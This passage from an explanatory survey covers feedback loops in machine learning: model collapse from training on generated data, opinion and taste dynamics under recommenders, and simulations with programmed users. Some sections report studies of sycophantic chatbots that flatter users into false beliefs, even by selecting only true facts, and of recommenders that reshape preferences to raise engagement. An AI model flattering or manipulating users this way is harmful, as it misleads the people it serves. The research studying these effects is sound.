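f(t+2) − f(t+1) = [b/(1 + δ)] · (f(t+1) − f(t))

If there is no penalty, the feedback strength b is the second change divided by the first. Suppose three successive models predict 0, 1 and 1.8 minutes. The changes are 1 and 0.8, so b is 0.8. The signal is 1 minute, which is what the second model learned when the first predicted 0, and the resting point is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 minutes. For a model that makes many predictions, Hardt multiplies each video's second change by its first, adds these products, and divides by the sum of the squared first changes.

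This works only if the signal and the feedback strength stay the same throughout. Suppose the signal rises from 1 to 1.1 between the two retrainings, perhaps because the weather turned wet, and nobody notices. The third model then predicts 1.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.9.

| | Three predictions | Inferred strength | Forecast | True resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal stays at 1 | 0, 1, 1.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
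| Signal rises to 1.1 | 0, 1, 1.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 5.5 |

A change of 0.1 in the signal doubles the forecast, while the true resting point moves by only a tenth. Hardt shows that one can no longer infer the feedback strength from the ratio without further assumptions about how the signal and the feedback change.

A fourth model can reveal a single jump in the signal. If the signal stays at 1.1, the next prediction is 2.62, the latest change is 0.72, and the ratio of the last two changes is 0.8 again. The difference between the two ratios is a sign that something changed. A steady trend in the signal is harder to detect. If the signal rises by 0.1 at every pass, the ratios are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and so on towards 1, much as they would be if the feedback were growing stronger.

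A better safeguard is to run two copies of the system on random halves of the users, with separate training data and different starting predictions. Any outside change affects both copies, so it cancels out of the gap between their predictions. If the copies start at 0 and 1 and the signal rises as before, the first predicts 0, 1 and 1.9 and the second predicts 1, 1.8 and 2.54. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64, so despite the drift it is multiplied each time by 0.8, the feedback strength.

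The formulas assume so much data that chance has no effect on training. With real data, chance could move the third prediction from 1.8 to 1.85, which would raise the forecast from 5 to 6.7. The researcher also has to know the penalty to work out b from the ratio. With δ = 0.25, a ratio of 0.8 means that b is 1, so the loop would have no resting point without the penalty.

### Generators trained on their own output

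Chance matters much more when a model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's output. The simplest example starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve, fitted to 100 numbers. Each new curve is then fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous curve.

The variance of the curve measures how spread out the numbers are. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so fitting the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean gives a value that is, on average, too small. With 100 numbers in each sample, each new curve has on average 99% of the variance of the one before. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

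Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by 99 instead of 100. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that with this correction the variance still shrinks to zero in every run, although its average over all runs stays constant. Gains and losses multiply, so a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the variance. Most runs therefore lose variance, while a few with very large variances keep the average up. As in the urn with equal crime, the feedback strength is 1 and there is no outside signal, so random errors are never corrected.

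Rare items disappear first. Suresh and colleagues derive a formula that gives a word appearing once in a large body of text about a 2% chance of surviving 100 generations, and a word appearing 100 times about an 86% chance. The time until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so they expect collapse to be slow for models trained on a lot of data, at least if those models behave like these simple distributions.

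In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on a language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on Wikipedia text. Each later generation started from the same base model and trained on text written by the previous generation. The model trained on real text had a perplexity of 34, where a lower score means better prediction of real text. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of the original text. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance declined only slightly.

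In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the internet pile up instead, and they compared the two cases. For a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship, the expected error after n generations is the first model's error multiplied by

n, if new data replace the old

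1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if data accumulate

After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the original if each new batch replaces the old data, and 1.63 times the original if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its random errors therefore shift the model by 1/n as much and add 1/n² as much to the squared error.

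Their experiments mostly agree. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. Under replacement, larger synthetic datasets slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With a generator of face images, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories used as real data, so the language experiments show that a model can preserve its original data, whoever wrote it.

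Later work examines how fast the data must grow. For a model that estimates an average, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that doubling the sample every generation limits the eventual error to twice that of the first sample. The tenth generation would then need about 1,000 times as much data as the original. *Context Collapse* (2026) finds that without accumulation, a fitted bell curve keeps some of its variance only if the samples grow faster than linearly. With accumulation, adding the same amount of data each generation is enough.

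Accumulating data limits new errors, such as chance losses, but doesn't remove those already in the first model. Fresh human data can remove them, and Hardt calculates how quickly, ignoring sampling errors. Suppose half of each round's new text comes from people and half from the latest model. If the developer trains only on the new text, the gap between the model and human writing halves every round, leaving 0.1% of it after ten rounds. If the developer also keeps all earlier text, and the initial amount equals what one round adds, 34% of the gap is left after ten rounds because the old text preserves early errors.

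The human share can even shrink towards zero, provided it does so slowly enough. When the developer trains only on new text, human shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually close the gap, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it. Experiments with GPT-2 in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) are consistent with this. Models trained only on synthetic documents collapsed, but models improved when each round added the same number of fresh documents to a growing number of synthetic ones. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact criterion for when repeatedly fitted bell curves avoid collapse as the real data dwindle.

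These calculations treat human writing as fixed, but people's vocabulary can change after they use chatbots, as the podcast study found. Suppose 40% of the training text comes from the last model, and a fifth of any change in the model's style also appears in the other 60%, which people write. The feedback strength is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and a lasting change in style would grow to 2.1 times its initial size. A developer who counted only the machine-written text would calculate a feedback strength of 0.4 and expect the change to grow to only 1.7 times its initial size.

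## Equations for people whose preferences or beliefs change

In the basic equations for retraining, people have no memory, so a researcher who wants to study lasting changes in tastes or opinions also needs an equation for how the person changes.

Dean and colleagues define a formal interaction model as a set of linked equations for a system and its users, in which the system's outputs change something about the users, such as their preferences. This definition excludes some feedback loops, such as the one simulated by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, in which the recommender's estimates of people's tastes kept changing while the tastes themselves stayed fixed.

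### What the equations are for

The survey lists four uses for such models. A video service could use a model to specify how simulated viewers behave, then test a recommender on them. It could monitor its real loop by estimating the model's parameters from logs, such as how much each cooking video adds to a viewer's interest in cooking. It could anticipate the effects of a different ranking. Finally, it could control the recommender's effect on viewers' tastes, perhaps by adding a measure of changing tastes to the recommender's objectives.

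These uses require different designs. A simulator needs detail, because it won't run until someone has written out every equation. Dean and colleagues recommend a simple model for anticipating effects, so that a researcher can see which part produces the result. A model for control shouldn't depend too closely on the exact form of its equations, since an intervention tuned to them may fail if they are slightly wrong.

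Monitoring requires measurable quantities. Mehta and colleagues could fit their model of delusional chats because labelled messages contain enough information to estimate how strong each influence is and how quickly it fades. Logs don't record attention span, but a researcher may be able to infer it from watch times. If several values fit the data equally well, more data of the same kind won't show which is right. A model that fits badly can also reveal a wrong assumption. When researchers tested the common assumption that people's enjoyment of an item stays the same however often they see it, it failed.

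### A simple opinion model

Let x be how far someone's view is from neutral, and x₀ where it started. At each pass, the recommender shows content that is g times as extreme as the person's present view, and the person moves a fraction k of the way towards it. Friends, habits and other news pull the person back towards the starting view with strength h:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k·(g·x(t) − x(t)) + h·(x₀ − x(t))

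The view stops moving when the two pulls cancel, which happens at

x = x₀ · h / (h − k(g − 1))

The table follows someone who starts at 1, with k = 0.1 throughout.

| | After 1 pass | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1.5, h = 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2 |
| g = 1.9, h = 0.1 | 1.09 | 1.86 | 4.55 | 6.71 | 10 |
| g = 2, h = 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 | none |
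| g = 1.5, no pull back | 1.05 | 1.63 | 11.5 | 131.5 | none |

After one pass, the top and bottom rows are identical. In the long run, one person's view doubles and the other's grows without limit.

The feedback strength is 1 + k(g − 1) − h, which is 0.95 in the top row and 0.99 in the next. With g = 1.9, the view settles at 5.5 times its starting value if the true pull back, h, is 0.11 instead of 0.10, but it never settles if h is 0.09. A researcher who knows h only to within 10% therefore can't tell whether this person's view will settle.

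### Why the extremes are rarer than the models suggest

*Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society* finds little evidence that most people live in bubbles, although radicalised groups exist at the fringes. Many models predict a much worse outcome, and the simple model suggests several reasons for this difference.

Modellers often leave out the forces that pull views back, represented by h. According to Dean and colleagues, most models of viewers' preferences cover one viewer and one recommender, with no friends or other viewers. Setting h to zero makes runaway views certain for any g above 1, so the prediction follows from the assumption. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) includes social ties and proves that, in its model, opinions settle and stronger ties reduce the influence of recommended content. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) derives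 a threshold of trust above which people and a chatbot lock each other into a false belief, but leaves open how opposing forces would change that threshold.

g also can't stay constant, because a site has a limited number of articles more extreme than the ones it has already shown, and people get bored or click on something else. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately reject some recommendations, and finds that this can limit how far their opinions drift.

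*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a person whose opinion changes in response to recommended headlines. Opinions range from −1 to 1, and each headline is either −1 or 1. The person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their present one and the headline, so it stays anchored to the original and never leaves that range. The chance of a click is 1/2 + (opinion × headline)/2, so people click more on headlines they agree with. The recommender mostly shows whichever side has had the higher click rate, and sometimes the other.

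Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and someone starts at 0.2. If every headline is on their side, their opinion settles at 0.6 and their click rate rises from 60% to 80%. If one headline in ten is from the other side, their opinion settles around 0.5 and their click rate around 70%. Rossi and colleagues find the same trade-off in their simulations: more randomness makes opinions less extreme but reduces clicks. Because each opinion is a weighted average, it can't become more extreme than the most extreme headline.

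However, the absence of extremes so far is weaker evidence than it looks. With g = 1.9 and h = 0.1, half of the eventual change takes 69 passes, or more than a year at one pass a week. An average also may not reveal the extremes. If 5% of users see content with g = 1.9 and everyone else sees content that matches their present view, the 5% end up ten times as extreme as they began, but the average rises by only 45%.

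### Tastes that move towards the recommendations

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, treat tastes as having many dimensions. They represent each person and each item by an arrow of length one, whose direction might stand for a mixture of genres. A person's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With p for the person, q for the item and η for how impressionable people are, each recommendation changes the person's taste as follows:

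new p = p + η · (affinity) · q, rescaled to length one

People move towards things they like and away from things they dislike, and they move further when they feel more strongly.

Suppose the service keeps recommending the same cooking show to someone whose taste is 60 degrees away from it, an affinity of 0.5. Each pass divides the tangent of that angle by 1 + η. (The paper's first proposition omits a factor of 2 from an exponent, but the proof includes it.) With η = 0.1, the affinity is 0.54 after one pass, 0.83 after ten and 0.97 after twenty. If the person had slightly disliked the show at first, repetition would have made them strongly dislike it.

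Getting high ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model. The service only has to find something the person likes a little and keep showing it. Its ratings will end up nearly perfect whether it found the person's favourite show or changed the person's preferences to match the show.

If the service gives each person the available item closest to their taste, their taste converges on that item. A thousand viewers with different tastes would end up with at most ten tastes if the service had ten shows. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. People don't split into two camps, as they can when everyone sees the same content, so a researcher who looked only for polarisation would miss mode collapse.

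They then ask whether a service can recommend things without changing people's tastes. Always showing the closest item fails, because the person drifts towards it. Mixing items on different sides of the person's taste can work, because the pulls cancel out on average. If two shows lie 30 degrees to either side, the service can pick between them at random. At 60 degrees this backfires, because a small chance move towards one show makes the person like it more and the other less, so the next moves tend to widen the gap. The method also requires that people become less impressionable over time (otherwise their tastes keep wobbling) and that the service knows or can work out their original tastes.

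The model leaves out boredom and anything else that would pull people back toward their earlier tastes, so it isn't surprising that tastes converge. Dean and Morgenstern don't test the update rule on real viewers, and they cite evidence that people tire quickly of similar content. Their warning about ratings doesn't depend on the full model, and holds wherever exposure to something makes people like it more.

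### A flattering chatbot and an ideal reasoner

Beliefs, unlike tastes, can be false. Some chatbot users have reportedly become convinced of bizarre ideas, which raises the question of whether they were reasoning badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models someone who makes no reasoning errors. She follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much to change a belief when new evidence arrives.

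She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts out 50% sure. In the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states a view. The chance that she says "dangerous" equals her present belief that vaccines are dangerous.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports what she just said, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
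4. She updates her belief, assuming that the reply was a true fact picked at random.

A fact that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so each one multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, seeing twelve more facts for danger than against it takes her past 99 to 1. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the false view within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

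With an impartial chatbot, spirals are very rare, because a lead of twelve misleading facts has less than a 1% chance of ever occurring. The rate of spirals rises with π, and the increase is already statistically significant at π = 0.1. At π = 1 the rate reaches 50%, because the replies contain no information about vaccines and she ends up certain of whichever view she happened to favour early on.

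In another version, the chatbot invents replies at random, regardless of what she has said. This also causes some spirals, but fewer at every value of π above zero, so false information alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison isolates the effect of the feedback loop because both chatbots make things up, but only one bases what it makes up on her last message.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first bars the chatbot from saying anything false, though it can still choose which fact to mention. Spirals become rarer but still increase with π, because the chatbot can choose facts that support the user's view. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the two facts supports her 64% of the time, so a flattering chatbot can report a supporting fact that often, compared with 40% of the time for an impartial one. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the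 false view, a chatbot that always flatters her with true facts will, on average, push her further towards it. If she starts at even odds, she passes that point after hearing three more misleading facts than facts that point the other way.

The second remedy is to warn the user. The informed user knows how the chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters (π), so she estimates π and the safety of vaccines together. Her rate of spirals is much lower, but still above the impartial baseline when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate declines, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. With both remedies, spirals are still more common than the baseline once π reaches 0.2. A chatbot restricted to facts misleads the informed user more often than one that lies, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

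### What the Bayesian models leave out

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) model a chatbot that draws its examples as if the user's stated guess were true, and a user who takes those examples for independent evidence. They prove that the average belief across many such users never changes, although each user grows more certain. A study that measures only average belief would therefore miss this growing certainty.

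Suppose everyone starts 60% sure of a false idea, and the evidence has the same strength as in the vaccine example. After one reply, 52% of people are 69% sure and 48% are 50% sure, so the average is still 60%. After very many replies, 60% of people are certain of the false idea and 40% are certain of the truth. A study that reported only the average belief would find no effect at any stage, so studies should also report the spread of beliefs.

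They also ran an experiment with 557 people, who had three rounds to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "goes up by 2". After each guess, a chatbot gave another set of numbers that fitted the rule. Of the people given sets from a random list, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those given sets chosen to fit their guess and 5.9% of those using an ordinary chatbot with no instructions on how to choose. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the one set up to confirm their guesses.

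The gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random list is large, at 24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). The evidence on confidence is weaker because 16% of the random-list group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Three rounds are too few to show a spiral.

The spiral rates in the vaccine model aren't forecasts, because Chandra and colleagues chose most of the numbers arbitrarily and counted people who reached 99% confidence even if they later recovered. For π, they used a rough figure of 50% to 70% from a benchmark of leading chatbots. Batista and Griffiths report that the chatbots in this benchmark were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. If π is the share of replies that ignore the truth, 14.7% may be a better estimate.

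Chandra and colleagues also argue that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot, but people who give its replies too little weight can resist better. Someone who gives each reply half its proper weight needs a lead of 23 misleading facts to spiral, instead of 12, and someone who ignores the chatbot never spirals. Their resistance also means they learn less from good chatbots. The woman in the model also has no friends, doctor or newspaper, so nothing like h pulls her back.

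The model also omits biases that work in the opposite direction. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point to people's preference for information that confirms what they believe, and to the tendency of people with psychosis to form confident beliefs from little evidence. A spiral can occur in the model without either bias, but estimating how often real conversations lead to one requires data.

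### When the person's standards change too

The vaccine model has a right answer, so the woman has clearly come to harm. With preferences, there may be no right answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He is then delighted with a change he would earlier have called a disaster.

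Suppose the first conspiracy video lowers Bob's satisfaction by 100 points, and each later one raises it by 100. By the third video, the total change is positive. A recommender that maximises satisfaction as people feel it at the time will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement have roughly this objective.

They compare eight standards by which one could judge such a system, and find a problem with each.

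| Whose standards count | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so manipulation can pay even sooner |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early views, including ones the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping someone grow beyond that, and can still reward harmful influence |
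| The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May rule out almost everything except doing nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less useful |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing passes |

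Sticking to a person's starting standards doesn't prevent influence. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he can't stand once he is living it. Dean and Morgenstern's aim of keeping tastes where they began has a similar drawback, since it would count against a service that taught someone to love opera.

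The choice can reverse the result of an ordinary survey. Suppose a viewer has a varied feed in January, and by July the recommender has filled it with cooking. She rates both kinds of feed out of 10 in both months.

| | Varied feed | Cooking feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings in January | 7 | 4 |
| Her ratings in July | 5 | 8 |
| July ratings she would have given without the recommender | 7 | 5 |

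In a routine satisfaction survey, she rates only the feed she has at the time, so her score rises from 7 to 8. The change of feed is a loss of 3 points by her January standards, a gain of 3 by her July standards, and a loss of 2 by the standards she would have had without the recommender.

Researchers can fill in the first two rows by asking people to rate both feeds on both dates, including the one they don't have. For the third row, they need a randomly chosen control group, which gives only an average, and they have to decide what "without the recommender" means. A chronological feed, such as the one on X, still shows posts from accounts that people followed because of the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues accept that a baseline of no influence is hard to define, and they advise more caution where it is hardest to define.

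Better data wouldn't settle which row should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence may seem welcome if we change Bob's story but keep all his numbers. For example, if the videos taught him a subject he had always expected to hate, most people would side with the later Bob. A researcher who reports that users are happier after a year with a system should therefore say whose standards the figure uses, and give the result under at least one other.

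## Simulations with programmed users

Most equations for how tastes and beliefs change describe one person using one system. On a real platform, thousands of people train the same recommender, so each person's choices affect what the others see. Equations that describe all of them are usually too complicated to solve. Researchers can instead write a program in which every user follows a rule for choosing items, run it for years of simulated time, and record what happens.

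### The procedure

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulated shopping on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm. Building such a simulation takes seven steps.

1. Start with data. The Amazon records, from 2018 to 2020, cover 1,021 people and 1,448 kinds of product, such as coffee. The Last.fm records, from 2006 to 2008, cover 366 people and 9,254 artists. The first six months of each are for setting up and testing the recommenders.
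2. Write a rule for what users choose by themselves.
3. Pick the recommenders. The study compared eight, each of which gives every user a list of 20 items. A user who follows the list picks one at random, with better chances for items that the recommender scores higher.
4. Set the adoption rate. The study used 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.
5. Set the retraining schedule. Here the recommender retrained at the end of each of 24 simulated months.
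6. Choose the outcome measures, which were the individual and collective Gini coefficients and the Jaccard similarity between users.
7. Repeat each run with new random draws. Five repeats of every combination come to 400 runs.

The real records also fix how many items each person chooses on each day, so the program decides only which ones.

The choice rule takes the most invention. In this study, 40% of the items a user considers are popular with everyone, 40% come from the user's own history, and 20% are unfamiliar. The program gives each of these items a score:

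score = c + G·log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here s is the total number of times users have chosen the item, G is the user's Gini coefficient, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and c is the user's average number of interactions. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to e^(score/τ), where τ is larger for people who explored more in the real data.

Since c is the same for every item, it has no effect on the choice. The rest of the score depends on general popularity and chance, so a user's own tastes affect the choice only through the items that come from their history. G determines how closely the user follows the crowd. Suppose people have chosen one product 99 times and another 9 times. With τ = 1 and no rarity bonus or noise, a user with G = 0.2 is 1.6 times as likely to choose the popular one, and a user with G = 0.6 is four times as likely. The study presents this rule as a reasonable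 default, not as a description of how shoppers choose.

### The diversity paradox

In their survey, Pappalardo and colleagues describe early simulations by Fleder and Hosanagar in which recommendations led each person to buy a wider range of products but concentrated total sales on fewer products. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Chloe's viewing changed in the same way.

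Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found the same pattern in an earlier version of the Amazon simulation. After 24 months, the average individual Gini was 11% to 35% lower with full adoption than with no adoption, depending on the recommender, while total purchases were more concentrated with most recommenders. They concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity.

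Four months later, largely the same team published *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, which repeats this comparison and adds one over time. At the end of the Last.fm runs, individual consumption was spread much more evenly at higher adoption rates with all eight recommenders. In the Amazon runs, the differences were small, and with some recommenders consumption was spread slightly less evenly at intermediate rates. But when the researchers followed the runs month by month, individual consumption became less evenly spread at every adoption rate. Recommendations therefore seem to diversify individual consumption when we compare the ends of runs with different adoption rates, but to narrow it when we follow a single run over time.

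### The run without recommendations

At an adoption rate of zero, the recommender keeps retraining but nobody follows its suggestions. Individual consumption still becomes less even during this run, so the effect of recommendations is the difference in evenness between this run and runs where users follow them, compared in the same month, rather than the decline within a single run.

These invented figures for the individual Gini show the difference.

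| | Month 1 | Month 24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Users follow them 80% of the time | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Gap | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.02 |

The Gini rises by 0.12 in the second row, but 0.10 of that rise happens without recommendations, so the second row alone overstates their effect. After two years, the users who follow recommendations still have the more even consumption.

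In the Amazon simulation, the curves for different adoption rates have similar shapes, so the gap between them changes little. The Last.fm curves vary somewhat more. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* calls the gain in individual diversity "illusory" because diversity declines within each run. The zero-adoption run doesn't support that, because diversity declines there too, without any recommendations. In this model, recommendations generally make people's consumption more even than it would otherwise be, while something else makes everyone's consumption less even over time.

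The way the study calculates the Gini coefficient may be partly responsible. It uses a person's whole consumption history, which grows every month. Suppose someone buys coffee every month, plus one thing they have never bought before. After the first month, they have bought two things once each, and their Gini is 0. After a year, they have bought coffee 12 times and 12 other things once each, which gives 0.42, and after two years it is 0.46. Their habits have not changed, and half their purchases each month are still new. Calculating the Gini separately for each month would avoid the problem.

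The choice rule may add to the decline, because users with less even consumption give more weight to popularity. But it can't fully explain the decline, which also occurs at full adoption, where nobody uses the rule.

The evidence that recommendations concentrate total demand is better. In the Amazon runs, concentration rises faster at first when adoption is higher, so runs with different adoption rates diverge. With SpectralCF, a recommender that mostly promotes bestsellers, the collective Gini ends at 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In the Last.fm runs, the differences are small, and concentration is often highest at intermediate adoption rates.

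Users influence one another even in the zero-adoption run, because they still consider whatever is popular among all users, as they might with a bestseller list. The gap therefore measures what recommendations add to that influence.

### A recommender that trains only once

The difference between full adoption and none combines the effect of having a recommender with the effect of retraining it on choices it has influenced. Separating these effects requires a third run, in which the recommender trains once and then stays the same. The early simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt included such a run. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) used one to study where people eat in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago.

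The simulation used phone location records for 4,000 residents of each area (8,000 in Chicago). It kept the date and length of every trip and changed only which restaurant or other food venue each person went to. The recommender retrained weekly for about three years. Once a venue had received 1.5 times its real number of visits, the recommender stopped suggesting it for the rest of the week. In the main runs, residents followed a recommendation on every food trip.

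With a recommender that retrained, 21% to 71% of the venues had gone three months without a visit from any simulated resident by the last six months, depending on the area and the algorithm. With a recommender that trained only once, the range was 5% to 30%. Retraining accounted for between 55% and 75% of the unvisited venues in every case. For example, if 40% of venues are unvisited with retraining and 14% without it, retraining accounts for 26 of the 40 percentage points, or 65%. In Boston, the number of unvisited venues levelled off within weeks when the recommender trained once, but with retraining it was still growing after three years.

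These venues may still have customers, because the residents are only a small part of the people in the location data. A venue with one visit in the original records could also by chance go three months without another, which is one reason to compare the two runs.

Weng and colleagues also measured how unevenly people split their time around people from four income groups, from 0 (an even mix) to 1 (one group only). Accuracy is how well each algorithm predicts real visits made before the simulation. These are the results for Boston.

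| What the algorithm recommends | Accuracy | Segregation | Unvisited venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the person already visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places with the same visitors as the person's usual ones (ItemKNN) | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places that similar people visit (UserKNN) | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places people commonly go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |
| No recommender (real visits) | – | 0.291 | – |

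The most accurate algorithm produces the most segregation because people often return to familiar places and the algorithm keeps sending them there. A company that chose its algorithm by accuracy on past data would pick this one and have no warning of the effect. But the algorithm with the second-lowest segregation leaves the most venues unvisited, so no single measure is enough to choose the best of the four.

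### How much depends on the choice rule

In a simulation, the measured effect of a recommender depends on what the programmed users would have done without it. For example, a recommender that spreads 20 meals a month over five restaurants broadens the choices of a user who would have alternated between two, but narrows the choices of one who would have tried twelve.

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, simulated 1,083 people in New York City using check-ins from the app Foursquare. The simulated users are programmed to settle into habits. When they don't follow a recommendation, they either try a new venue or return to an old one, most often one they have visited many times. The chance of trying a new venue is 0.6·n^(−0.21), where n is the number of different venues they have visited, so it falls from 37% after ten venues to 23% after a hundred.

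Against that baseline, every recommender made individuals' visits more even. The average individual Gini fell from about 0.2 with no adoption to 0.09 with full adoption of MultiVAE, a neural network. But people were discovering many of the same places. The most popular tenth of venues received 57% of first-time visits, compared with 33% in the original data.

Chaney and colleagues gave their users a very different rule. All 100 users are invented, with fixed tastes, and they always see a ranked list with some new items mixed in. They multiply how much they expect to like each item by its position raised to the power −0.8, and choose the item with the highest result. An item in second place therefore has to be 1.74 times as appealing as the one in first place to be chosen over it, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times. Nobody can choose the same item twice, so every item in a user's history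 has a count of 1, and the individual Gini used in the Amazon study would be 0 for every user in every run. The simulation can therefore show people becoming more alike, but not people repeatedly choosing a few favourites.

| Simulation | What users do without a recommendation | What the rule excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Choose from new items during the start-up period | Repeat choices and changing tastes |
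| *The Diversity Paradox revisited* | Choose among popular, familiar and unfamiliar items | Liking one familiar item more than another, apart from popularity and chance |
| Mauro and colleagues | Explore, or return to old places | Changing the type of venue because of a recommendation |
| Weng and colleagues | Go where they really went | Returning by themselves to a place they found through the app |

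Weng and colleagues use people's real visits instead of inventing a rule, so nobody's independent behaviour can change. A simulation built this way can't produce anything like what happened on X, where people kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them.

So the claim that recommendations diversify individual consumption depends heavily on the choice rule. One result about total demand is more consistent. In the Amazon, Last.fm, New York and four-city simulations, ItemKNN concentrated demand less than the other recommenders or left the fewest venues unvisited. In New York it reduced the collective Gini by about 7%, whereas MultiVAE raised it by 47%. These studies use different choice rules, so no single rule can explain the result, but they share an author and much of their design, including how users pick from the recommended list. A replication by a separate team with its own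 code would be a stronger test.

### What a simulation can establish

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) argue that most recommender simulations are experiments, because the researcher changes one thing, holds everything else fixed and measures the difference. They say simulations should therefore meet the standards of experiments, and that many don't because researchers define outcomes inconsistently and leave out important details of their methods.

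Four simulations of filter bubbles differ on what causes them. In two, the feedback loop makes people's consumption more uniform. In the other two, users' own biases narrow what they consume, and recommendations change the speed of the narrowing or even prevent it. The disagreement may come from the choice rules, since only the second pair gave users biases, but the studies also measured different things, such as how one person's choices change over time and how much two people's choices overlap. One study that measured both found that recommendations reduced narrowing within each person while making people more alike.

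Winecoff and colleagues also reproduced the study by Chaney and colleagues. Despite its detailed published description, reproducing this and one other simulation took months of trial and error. The original study paired each user with the one who was most similar according to the recommender's estimates, then measured how much their choices overlapped. The replication team at first paired users by their true tastes instead. The difference was one line of code among hundreds, but it reversed some of the conclusions.

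In an invented example, Maya, Tom and Lena each watch ten videos. Maya's true tastes are closest to Tom's, but the recommender treats her as similar to Lena. The study compares the overlap in the videos each pair watches with the overlap under an ideal recommender that has access to everyone's true tastes.

| Pair | Shared videos | Shared under the ideal | Difference in Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
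| Maya and Tom (similar tastes) | 2 | 4 | −0.14 |
| Maya and Lena (similar to the recommender) | 6 | 1 | +0.38 |

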